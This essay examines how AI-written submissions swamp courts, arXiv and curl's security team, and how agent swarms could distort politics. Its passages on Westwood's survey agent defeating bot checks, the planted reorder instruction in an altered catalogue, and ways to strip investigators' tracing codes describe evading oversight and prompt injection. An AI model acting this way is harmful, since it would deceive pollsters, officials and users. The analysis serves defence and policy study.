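Courts and scientific archives need people to read most of what they receive, whereas an exchange can process millions of extra orders by computer. The effort of writing used to limit how much people sent. AI has removed most of that effort but has reduced the work of reading much less, so queues lengthen and good submissions can get lost among bad ones. US federal courts, the research archive arXiv and many software projects have seen large increases in submissions. Most of the senders so far seem to be people using AI to write, not agents acting on their own, and some of what they send is well worth reading.

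### A small increase can cause a long delay

Suppose an office can handle an average of 100 applications a day, and they arrive at random. In the simplest standard model of a queue, where handling times also vary at random, the mean time from arrival to decision is:

Mean delay in days = 1 / (100 − arrivals per day)

| Arrivals a day | Mean delay | Applications in the office, on average |
|---|---|---|
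| 50 | 0.02 days | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 9 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 110 | Keeps growing | 10 more each day |

Even an office with spare capacity sometimes has a queue, because it can't use an idle hour on Monday to read an application that arrives on Tuesday. If the office can read 100 applications a day, an increase in arrivals from 90 to 99 a day makes the delay ten times as long, because few idle hours are left in which to catch up. Above 100 a day, the office never catches up. At 110 a day, the backlog after 100 days is 1,000 applications, or ten days' work.

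Average quality can fall as well. If 20 of the 100 applications are good and the total rises to 400 without adding any good ones, the share that are good drops from 20% to 5%. An office that still reads 100 a day, picked at random, will find about five good ones and leave about 15 unread.

### Two papers a month

arXiv is a free archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators check what comes in. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few people far above it.

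On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at once, and called the cap a stopgap. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks (Gault, 404 Media, 2026).

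Submissions then rose again, to a record 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported. The total might have risen further without the cap, so this doesn't prove that the cap failed. But at two papers each, 42,152 submissions require at least 21,076 submitters, so a few prolific authors can't account for most of the volume. The cap also counts a paper only against the person who submits it. The weblog telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get round the cap by having different co-authors submit.

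Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the time volunteers can spare. A researcher whose AI agents run analyses overnight may go from a question to a result in days, and would have to hold back good papers. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a paper rejected by mistake uses up half of its author's monthly allowance.

### When the extra submissions are good

The 400-application example assumes the extra submissions are worthless. The recent history of curl, a free program for transferring data, shows that an institution can be overwhelmed even by submissions that have value. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and other products. Anyone can report a vulnerability in curl, a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

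The curl project received about two security reports a week in the first half of 2025 (Stenberg, *Death by a thousand slops*, 2025). About 20% were AI "slop", such as reports of crashes that had never happened, and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. A false report still took time to disprove. Assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the security team's seven members (Stenberg, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, 2025).

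Curl had paid for valid vulnerability reports since 2019 but stopped on 1 February 2026, hoping to get less slop. A few days later, Stenberg thought this might not make much difference, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. The quality of reports improved sharply from March. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported that 15–16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities and that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By May, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), curl was receiving more than one a day.

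On these figures, curl went from one confirmed vulnerability about every ten weeks to about one a week. Users benefited from the repairs, but the maintainers had more to do than ever. They can close a false report once they have disproved it, but for a real flaw they also have to write a patch, work out when the flaw appeared and publish an advisory. Stenberg was working more than the usual 50 hours a week and worried about the rest of the team.

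Curl can't ignore the reports. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, notes that a real vulnerability endangers users whoever or whatever found it. Attackers can run the same AI tools. And if curl refused to list a real vulnerability in the public catalogue, the reporter could appeal and someone else would list it.

So the maintainers tried another way to reduce the load and refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called this possibly their best decision in a long while. They rested, caught up on other work and knew of no resulting harm by the end of the month, though it was too early to be sure. But the relief didn't last, and Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026 described a stretch with about ten new reports a day.

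Two days later curl began handling less serious reports in public, so that more people could help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) estimates in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of recent reports fell below the "high" severity level. The drawback is that attackers may learn of a flaw slightly before users get the fix.

Other projects have received a different mix of valid and invalid reports. Submissions to the bug-reporting platform HackerOne rose 76% in the year to March 2026, and the valid share held steady at 25%, according to the Financial Times' *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* (2026). So the number of valid reports must also have risen by about 76%. Submissions to a rival platform, Bugcrowd, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, but Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that most were false or of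 low quality.

### Suing without a lawyer

The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily stopped accepting stories in February 2023, when AI-written stories pushed submissions to five times the usual number. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) contrast the magazine with the US federal courts, which can't refuse cases wholesale and can't hire more judges unless Congress creates the posts.

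People who represented themselves filed an average of about 23,000 new federal lawsuits a year between 2005 and 2022. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* gives Shah and Levy's later counts as 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. These figures exclude prisoners' cases. Self-represented people brought about 11% of civil cases for two decades and 16.8% in 2025. The cases aren't ending any faster, and they involve more paperwork. By mid-2025, they added 158% more entries to an average court's records in their first 180 days than before modern AI.

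How much AI contributed is uncertain, because everyone got access to it at the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. In a sample of 1,600 complaints, Shah and Levy's detector found AI-written text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The increase was concentrated in cases that mainly require a clear account of events, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and was essentially absent from patent and securities cases, as one would expect if AI were helping people write.

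*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that self-represented filings rose from 4,152 a quarter before ChatGPT to 6,423 after it. The extra cases make up 35% of the new total. After allowing for the usual rate of false alarms, 13.9% of the later complaints written without a court form showed signs of AI drafting. That figure covers only two categories of case, but it suggests that detected AI writing accounts for less than half of the increase. The rest may come from people who used AI for advice or rewrote its drafts, or from other causes.

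These litigants benefit, but the benefit is hard to measure. Most people used to be unable to write a federal complaint without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI were substantially more likely to come from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample, so a few habitual litigants don't account for these complaints. But the growth isn't clearly concentrated among the groups with the least money.

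AI-assisted complaints were also no more likely to win, and judges or parties dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. AI may have encouraged people with weaker cases to sue, so this doesn't show that it made anyone's case worse. Shah and Levy saw little change in the quality of self-represented cases overall. If they are right, the number of deserving cases has grown roughly in proportion to the total, and a court that discouraged all of the extra filings would also turn away people with deserving cases.

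### Job applications

Unlike courts, employers don't have to read everything, so applicants bear more of the burden. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work, and 100 employers each have one vacancy and time to read 100 applications. If everyone applies for ten jobs, each employer receives 100 applications and can read them all. If agents let everyone apply for all 100 jobs, each employer receives 1,000 and reads a tenth of them. Each person still has about ten applications read, and there are still only 100 jobs.

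Someone who keeps applying for ten jobs by hand while the other applicants use agents will have only about one application read. People may therefore feel forced to use agents even if nobody gains from the extra applications.

Language models can also help applicants, such as good workers who write poor letters. Shah and Levy cite research by Wiles and colleagues as evidence that the models can help people look for work. But if anyone can easily produce a polished letter, employers learn less from reading one. They may then rely more on software to choose whom to interview, which can lead to the shared rejections found in the pymetrics hiring data.

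### People with AI, or agents by themselves?

Shah and Levy describe the rise in lawsuits as the result of many individuals independently deciding to sue. A text detector can't show whether someone asked for help with a paragraph or left the whole task to an agent. The evidence from courts and arXiv therefore shows the effects of text that takes little effort to produce, and autonomous agents could add to those effects.

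Automation is further along in software security. Ross McKerchar, the security chief at Sophos, told the Financial Times that some bad reports come from beginners and some from experienced researchers misled by their agents. He also described developers who have built fully automated systems to scan software and submit reports, which are "creating absolute carnage". Stenberg has seen something in between at curl, where some contributors don't seem to understand the code changes their agents produced.

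*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan that the curl project had requested by enrolling in a free service from Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. At one report a day, 45 would be more than six weeks' worth. The maintainers confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

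An institution's options depend on whether agents or people are responsible. One company running an automated scanner can agree to send fewer reports or check them better first, whereas nobody can negotiate with 20,000 authors or litigants. But each of those people has to decide to submit something, while an automated system can keep submitting until somebody stops it.

### What each filter stops, and whom it keeps out

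Institutions can limit submissions in several ways, all of which risk excluding people with something worthwhile to send. (Public consultations face the same choice, with political influence also at stake.)

| Filter | What it stops | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per person | Large numbers from one sender | People with many good submissions |
| Fee or deposit | Submissions worth less to the sender than the charge | People who can't afford to pay |
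| Identity check | Banned senders who return under a new name | People who need anonymity or lack the right documents |
| Reputation | Careless or dishonest strangers | Newcomers and people outside established institutions |
| AI screening | Duplicates, missing evidence and obvious errors | People whose good submissions look unusual |

**Caps** work best when a few senders cause most of the trouble. Curl allows each contributor two open proposals for code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. Unlike arXiv's monthly limit, this cap lets people submit again as soon as the maintainers have dealt with an earlier proposal, so it delays fast contributors with good proposals less.

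Whether a fee deters senders depends on what they hope to gain. Suppose a project pays $500 for a valid report and asks for a $50 deposit, which it returns only if the report is valid. A report with a 5% chance of being valid, the average at curl in early 2025, would lose its sender $22.50 on average. At 15%, the rate in spring 2026, the sender would gain $32.50 on average. The deposit would have discouraged much of the slop but not the large number of better reports that came later.

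Federal courts already charge $405 to file a case, about double the median fee in state courts, and filings rose anyway. Many of these cases involve large sums. For instance, disputes between people from different states must usually concern more than $75,000, and even a 1% chance of winning that much is worth $750, more than the fee. A fee high enough to deter such cases would also shut out people with strong claims and little money unless the court waived it for them.

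**Identity checks** are necessary for bans and caps to work. Stenberg tried banning people who sent AI slop, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. Even with a check, a correctly identified person can still send far too much, and may not have written or read what they submit.

A sender's reputation can be very informative. The security company Aisle, whose staff check what its AI tools find, has reported 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual (Stenberg, 2026, *A curl audit by Aisle*). It makes sense to read such a sender's reports first. Requiring a reputation is harsher. Since January 2026, new arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from an existing author. Before that, an academic email address was enough.

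arXiv also relies on other institutions' judgement. In late 2025 it began to require outside peer review for computer science papers that survey a field or argue for a position, and The Decoder reported that it might extend the rule to other subjects. The safety researcher Stephen Casper, whom MEXC quotes, objected that the young, people without much computing power and people at less experienced institutions write a disproportionate share of such papers.

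**AI screening** is the only one of these filters that adds reading capacity. In the earlier example, 20 of the 400 daily applications are good. If software passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad, staff receive 18 good and 38 bad. They can easily read all 56, but two good applications a day never reach a person. If senders use their own AI to revise bad applications until 30% of them pass, staff receive 132 a day, which is over the office's limit again.

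A screening model may also share the sender's mistakes. Stenberg finds that AI tools are still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, and a similar model could easily have let through the 36 ordinary bugs in Anthropic's email. Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* describes a more careful arrangement at the software company Splunk, which gives the screening model details of its products and known false alarms but leaves the final verdict to people. This is a vendor's account of its own practice, and the arrangement still requires human time for every verdict.

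An institution can also use a screen to decide what to read first instead of what to reject. This suits courts, where a mistaken refusal could deprive someone of a legal right. Sherman reports in *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* that federal judges are urging courts to adapt how they manage cases and to offer safe technical help rather than restrict access. If a court receives more cases than it can decide, its backlog will still grow, but sorting can keep an urgent case from waiting behind hundreds of hopeless ones.

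## Can large numbers of agents distort politics?

Elected officials, unlike courts, often treat the number of letters, likes or poll answers as evidence of what the public wants. Someone whose agents can pose as thousands of people could therefore distort politics without changing anyone's mind. This is probably a more immediate danger than AI persuading voters, although experiments show that it can do that too. AI-made material has reached large audiences in recent elections, but nobody seems to have measured an effect on votes. There is also no public evidence that a swarm of autonomous agents was active in any of these elections.

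### From botnets to swarms

In the Science article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of AI swarms that are harder to catch than traditional botnets. A traditional botnet is a set of automated accounts that repeat one message on a schedule, and platforms can catch it because the accounts behave too much alike to be independent. The researchers define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they post, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

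Suppose a company secretly uses AI agents to turn residents against a new bus lane. One agent has posted in the neighbourhood group for a year as a retired nurse, mostly about gardening. Another poses as a student. They never use the same wording, and when a real neighbour says the lane would help disabled passengers, the "nurse" answers that point. If complaints about parking get more replies than complaints about cost, more of the accounts take up parking. Residents see a dozen apparently unconnected people who dislike the plan.

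In 2016, staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of their content, and a later study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue in Science that human labour limited such operations through its cost, its pace and how much they could experiment, and that agents remove these limits. Agents can also map a social network, find receptive communities and join them. People there adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, so many seemingly independent accounts that agree can sway them more than evidence would.

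The later steps are more speculative. Chatbots may learn from the fabricated chatter and repeat it. Tailored harassment may drive critics out of public life, and people who realise that much of what they read is fake may stop trusting real people too. At the extreme, coordinated efforts to cast doubt on courts or electoral commissions could make postponing an election acceptable. Schroeder and colleagues say all of this depends on how platforms and governments behave.

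The first step may be the weakest. The 2016 operation might have failed to change opinions because few of the people who saw it were open to changing sides, in which case cheaper posts wouldn't have helped. Agents also can't create the human attention they would need to learn which messages work. To tell reliably whether one message gets clicks from 2.5% of viewers and another from 2%, an operator needs about 14,000 views of each. In the article's scenario, agents run thousands of experiments an hour, but a thousand such tests would take 28 million views. More efficient methods need fewer views, but clicks are still a poor guide to votes.

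USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulated social network in which ten agents promoted a fictitious candidate to 40 others. The results were consistent when the researchers expanded the network to 500 agents. The researchers gave the ten agents their goal, so the agents worked out only how to pursue it. The audience was also made up of agents, so the study can't show whether people would have believed the campaign.

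### Persuading one person at a time

Experiments provide strong evidence that a conversation with AI can change people's political opinions. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The average condition moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive one by about 16. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36–42% of the effect remained.

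In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates, which are usually firmer. In an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

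These effects are large for political persuasion, but a shift of 3.9 points on a scale doesn't mean that 3.9% of people changed their vote. The participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which most voters wouldn't choose to do. If a campaign got 1% of voters to have such a conversation and 4% of those switched sides, it would gain four votes in every 10,000. That could decide only an extremely close race, and some of the effect would have faded if the conversations took place weeks before the election.

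Hackenburg and colleagues also found that tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion much less than training or prompting a model to persuade. So a swarm's ability to personalise messages may matter less than Schroeder and colleagues suggest. The most persuasive models used many factual claims in their answers, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

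AI can also persuade people to give up false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories in conversations with 2,190 people who believed them. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

### Faking a majority

A false consensus can sway people even when the individual messages aren't persuasive. Suppose a reader starts with even odds on whether a local plan is good, and thinks any stranger's opinion on it is right 60% of the time. One stranger's opposition should move the reader to 1.5 to 1 against the plan, and ten independent opponents should move them to about 58 to 1 (1.5^10). If one operator runs all ten accounts, their agreement is worth no more than a single opinion, but the reader can't tell.

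Using many agents to distort politics raises the correlation problem again, except that somebody creates the correlation on purpose and hides it. In the naming game, a few stubborn agents could sometimes overturn a convention, but the other agents had to interact with them, whereas people can ignore a stranger's account. For example, OpenAI's investigators found that batches of comments Iranian operators wrote using ChatGPT attracted few likes, views or replies, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

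A swarm of agents that spends a year building relationships might have more influence, but nobody seems to have tested this on a real community, and a realistic test would be hard to run ethically. Agents can more easily reach officials and pollsters, who have to pay some attention to whoever responds.

### How many false answers move a poll?

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents an agent that completes online surveys by itself. For each survey, the software gave the model (OpenAI's o4-mini) a made-up age, income, education, home state and party. The software also kept a record of earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and typed answers one key at a time, with typos and corrections.

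Survey companies include questions meant to catch bots and careless people. Westwood ran 20 of these checks 300 times each, and the agent failed only 10 of the 6,000 trials. One question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the agent always typed 17. When asked to do something few people can, such as write code in the old programming language FORTRAN, it nearly always declined.

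The agent was also easy to bias. When asked about the 2028 presidential election, it chose the Republican 38.3% of the time by default, 97.3% when told to favour Republicans and 1% when told to favour Democrats. The party affiliation it stated hardly changed, so a pollster who checked the balance of parties in the sample would not notice the bias.

Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. In a sample of that size, a lead of one percentage point is about 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate would reverse it.

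Random error on the lead in such a poll is about five points either way, so a one-point lead means little. Averaging many polls cancels out most of the random error, but not the effect of false answers that all favour one candidate. In another of Westwood's calculations, an attacker adds fewer than 30 answers to each of five polls out of ten. Each affected poll shifts by about two points without looking strange by itself, and the average shifts by about one point, which can make a narrow lead look like a tie.

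An attacker's main difficulty is getting fake respondents into the sample. If a survey company invites 1,600 people at random from a panel of 100,000, an attacker needs about 1,000 fake members on the panel to expect 16 invitations. Westwood thinks polls that anyone can join are most at risk, and that polls which select people by random telephone number or home address are probably immune.

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that passing a survey's checks doesn't show that an agent can last inside a managed panel. Companies such as Prolific track members' behaviour and devices over time and look for groups of accounts that act alike. The critics also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can repeat the test. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction between passing a survey and lasting in a panel is sound.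 Such monitoring might detect agents by the similarity of their answers. Westwood's 300 invented people answered a questionnaire about the desire for chaos almost identically, averaging 1.14 on a scale from 1 to 7. A few dozen of them among 1,600 real people would be much harder to spot.

Agents don't yet seem to be common in surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study in which a detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. It flagged 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but the poor quality of those answers suggested scripted bots rather than AI. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which outsiders can't examine. In tests, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by ordinary chatbots and one in-house agent, but there is no sign that anyone had designed these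 to evade it, as a serious attacker would.

### Twenty thousand letters about gas heaters

Public consultations are easier to enter than survey panels, because anyone may write in. In June 2025, the board that regulates air quality in and around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, whereas most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

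A lobbying consultant, Matt Klink, had hired CiviClick, a firm that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for such campaigns. The headline of Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation, goes further than the article, which reports that it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied using AI in this case, though the firm offers AI tools that personalise messages. Clevinger had earlier described contacting more than half a million people from the firm's database. If 20,000 of them agreed to send a letter, the response rate would be about 4%, so the volume alone doesn't prove forgery.

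The evidence on whether the named people consented is more troubling. The agency's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on comments. Five replied, of whom two had sent their letters and three knew nothing about them. With only five replies, the true share of unauthorised letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the people who replied were typical. Takemura also reports that several messages in different people's names came from one CiviClick address, and that one email thanked the agency's chief for opposing a rule the agency itself had written.

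The effect on the vote is uncertain too. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, and two changed votes would have reversed the result. But nearly 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders hadn't written them. Ten people named in a campaign against air-quality rules in the San Francisco Bay Area also said they hadn't written the messages sent in their names. Forged comments are older than language models. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments sent to a federal agency about internet regulation in 2017 were fake. But agents could make each forgery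 different, which would make them harder to recognise than form letters.

### What happened in recent elections

According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), commentators expected the 2024 US presidential race to be the "first AI election". Deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) appeared that year in campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but nobody showed that they had decided a result. Similar warnings preceded the US midterms of 3 November 2026.

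AI was more visible in the 2026 U.S. midterm campaign than in the 2024 cycle. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a Wesleyan Media Project count of 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in 2024. These advertisements did not involve agents or fake supporters.

The best-documented foreign attempt began on 20 October, the day after early voting opened in Texas. A video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group that in 2024 had spread a similar falsehood about Tim Walz, then the Democratic vice-presidential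 candidate. By the next morning, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools were repeating the accusation to testers. No reliable reporting on the claim existed yet, so the tools drew on the false material. It is not known how many voters received such an answer.

OpenAI has also exposed several operations that used its models. In one, Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. In another, Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Some of the centre's false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a China-linked campaign about American data centres that had no meaningful reach beyond its own accounts.

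| Attempt | Known reach | Effect on opinion or votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian staff posing as Americans on Twitter, 2016 | 1% of users saw 70% of the content | None detected | Schroeder and colleagues |
| Iranian operators posing as journalists, 2025–26 | Nearly 100 articles; few reactions to comments | No published measurement | Antoniuk |
| China-linked campaign on data centres, 2026 | Little beyond its own accounts | No sign of a shift | OpenAI |
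| Video about Talarico, October 2026 | Over 850,000 viewers in a day | No published measurement | Council on Foreign Relations |
| AI-generated advertisements, 2026 midterms | 220 advertisements worth over $137 million | No published measurement | Xinhua |

As far as anyone has shown, people directed all of these operations. OpenAI's investigators wrote that the Russian and Iranian operations closely resembled those of the years before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, Drozdiak (2026) reported in mid-October that foreign governments were using AI to plan large propaganda campaigns, but that it was unclear whether they were using those tactics on the midterms.

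The lack of a known swarm is only moderately reassuring. OpenAI can find operations that use its own models, but not those that run an open model on private computers. A good swarm would also be hard to recognise. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weakening cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry, so fewer people may be comparing what they see. The study of the 2016 operation appeared in 2023, and good estimates for 2026 may also take years. Even then, a survey of a few thousand people could easily miss an effect large enough to decide a close race.

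### AI that helps citizens take part

Much of the political use of AI is ordinary and helpful. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that people mostly ask chatbots for political facts, and much less often for advice such as whom to vote for. In one audit, answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly about 92% to 95% accurate, with lower accuracy in Spanish. Only 8% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, but that is around 20 million people. If each had asked one question about how to vote, more than a million would have received a wrong answer at those accuracy rates.

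*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests in which chatbots also consistently rejected familiar election conspiracy theories. But most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

An agent could read a 300-page planning proposal, tell its owner that page 212 affects their street, and help them object before the deadline. Schroeder and colleagues accept that openly disclosed tools of this kind could help people who lack time or fluency in the language. But a thousand residents who use the same agent may send similar letters within hours of one another, the same pattern a detector would use to identify a swarm.

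### What would defences cost anonymous speakers?

Whistleblowers and dissidents often need to speak anonymously, so a defence against fake accounts can silence them. The first measure that Schroeder and colleagues propose, constant monitoring for suspicious coordination, doesn't require names. It examines how accounts behave, not whether their claims are true. The harm it does depends on its mistakes. If a platform has 100 million real accounts and 1 million fake ones, a detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real accounts will flag 900,000 fake accounts and 1 million real ones. A warning label would annoy the real users, but a demand for identity papers could force some of them to stop posting.

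Users could instead choose a filter that labels or hides suspicious posts. Anonymous people could still speak, though they may lose part of their audience. Swarms could also file false reports to get opponents' posts hidden. Governments or platforms could also deploy their own openly labelled agents to answer manipulation. This wouldn't directly reveal anyone's identity, but Schroeder and colleagues consider it perhaps the most dangerous countermeasure, since a government could use it to drown out dissent.

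Requiring proof that each account belongs to a person would do more to stop one operator from running thousands, but it could also do the most harm. Millions of people lack identity documents, and a leaked database could expose dissidents. A system that confirms someone is a real person without telling the platform who they are would reduce this danger, if users trusted whoever did the checking. Operators could still hijack or rent verified accounts. Small fees work less well. At $1 an account, 20,000 fake supporters would cost a lobbying campaign only $20,000, and an ordinary card payment would link a real dissident to their account.

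Some measures place almost no burden on anonymous speakers. Platforms can refuse to pay for fake engagement, and regulators can pursue the firms that sell it, although neither would deter a foreign government. California already requires operators to disclose their bots when they use them to try to influence people about politics. Complying is easy, but dishonest operators can ignore the law until someone catches them.

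Officials can also make fake supporters less useful by not counting letters. The Los Angeles regulator is considering a secure portal for comments, which would make impersonation harder but might require people to identify themselves. It could instead accept anonymous comments for the facts and arguments they contain. It could then measure public support separately by surveying residents chosen at random by home address, so that another 20,000 emails would not increase the measured opposition.

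## Can an agent be traced and stopped, and who answers for it?

Investigators can often trace an AI agent to an account if a company hosts its model and keeps records. Tracing is much harder if the owner runs the model privately. Stopping an agent may require several companies to act, because one can cut off its money while another has to shut it down. Courts have so far held people and companies responsible for what AI systems do, not the systems themselves. But they have decided few cases, and hardly any rules deal with groups of agents that have different owners.

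### One bad purchase

Suppose the owner of a leaking washing machine asks an agent to buy a new pump and approves payments of up to $150. One company runs the agent, and another hosts its language model. The agent looks up the part in an online catalogue that an attacker has altered. Its answer recommends a dishonest seller and contains an instruction to order again if no confirmation arrives within ten minutes. No confirmation arrives, and by the time the owner notices, the agent has bought three pumps for $140 each, none of which fits.

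Each party holds different evidence and can stop a different part of the process.

| Party | Record it needs | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The request and the limits they approved | Future payments, by withdrawing permission |
| Agent company | Every tool request, answer and action, with times | The running agent |
| Model provider | Text sent to and from the model, by account | The account's access to the model |
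| Catalogue | The answer it gave, and who changed the entry | The false entry |
| Seller | The order, the agent's identity and proof of permission | Delivery, if the seller is honest |
| Bank or card network | The payment and the credential used | Further payments, and sometimes past ones |

The bank's records alone would make it look as if the owner had bought three pumps. The agent company's log would contain the planted instruction, but not the name of whoever wrote it. Investigators would need the owner's request, the agent's log and the catalogue's edit history to establish that the owner wanted one pump and an attacker caused the other two orders.

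The log should come from the software around the model, because a model's own account of what it did can be wrong. Even a complete log shows only that the agent read the instruction and then ordered again. To test whether the instruction caused the repeat order, the company could rerun the agent from just before it read the instruction, with the instruction removed.

### Tracing an agent from outside

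Victims usually can't see these records. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the victim sees what an agent did but not the account behind it, while the model provider has logs for every account but doesn't know which session caused the harm. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim was reconstructing the attack while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own tests. The source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

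Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make that connection quickly. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive code where the agent will read it, for example "RMA-7T4Q19" in a customer-service reply. It then asks the model provider to search a short period of its logs for the code. A random string of six letters and digits has about 2.2 billion possible combinations, so an accidental match is unlikely. In tests, the method identified the right session almost every time if the agent's operator wasn't trying to hide.

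A criminal could remove the code by using software to reword everything the agent reads. For such cases, the researchers use features that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so removing them also makes the agent worse at the task.

The method works only while the agent is still reading something that investigators can write to, and only if the provider has kept its logs. It can't find agents whose owners run an open model on their own computers. It also identifies only an account, which a criminal may have opened with someone else's documents. Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigations can solve individual cases, and that human attackers are hard to trace too. They worry that agents could cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

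### What an identifier proves

Operators could make much of this tracing unnecessary by giving their agents IDs. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose an ID for each running copy of an agent, since two copies of one model may serve different people and behave differently. The ID could link to a person or company that answers for the agent. A registry could hold the name and, as with car number plates, disclose it only to those with a good reason to ask.

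Existing identifiers don't trace agents well. A login token works with one service, so it can't show that the same agent caused trouble on three websites, or that ten temporary helper agents belong to one parent agent. IP addresses can change, and many users may share one.

An ID shows which agent made a request, unless someone has stolen the ID. It doesn't show that the owner wanted the request or that the agent is safe. Chan and colleagues suggest adding certificates for properties such as which tools the agent can use, or whether it deletes sensitive information afterwards. A certificate can go out of date as the agent keeps running, and the certifier may not have checked anything. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified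 sites.

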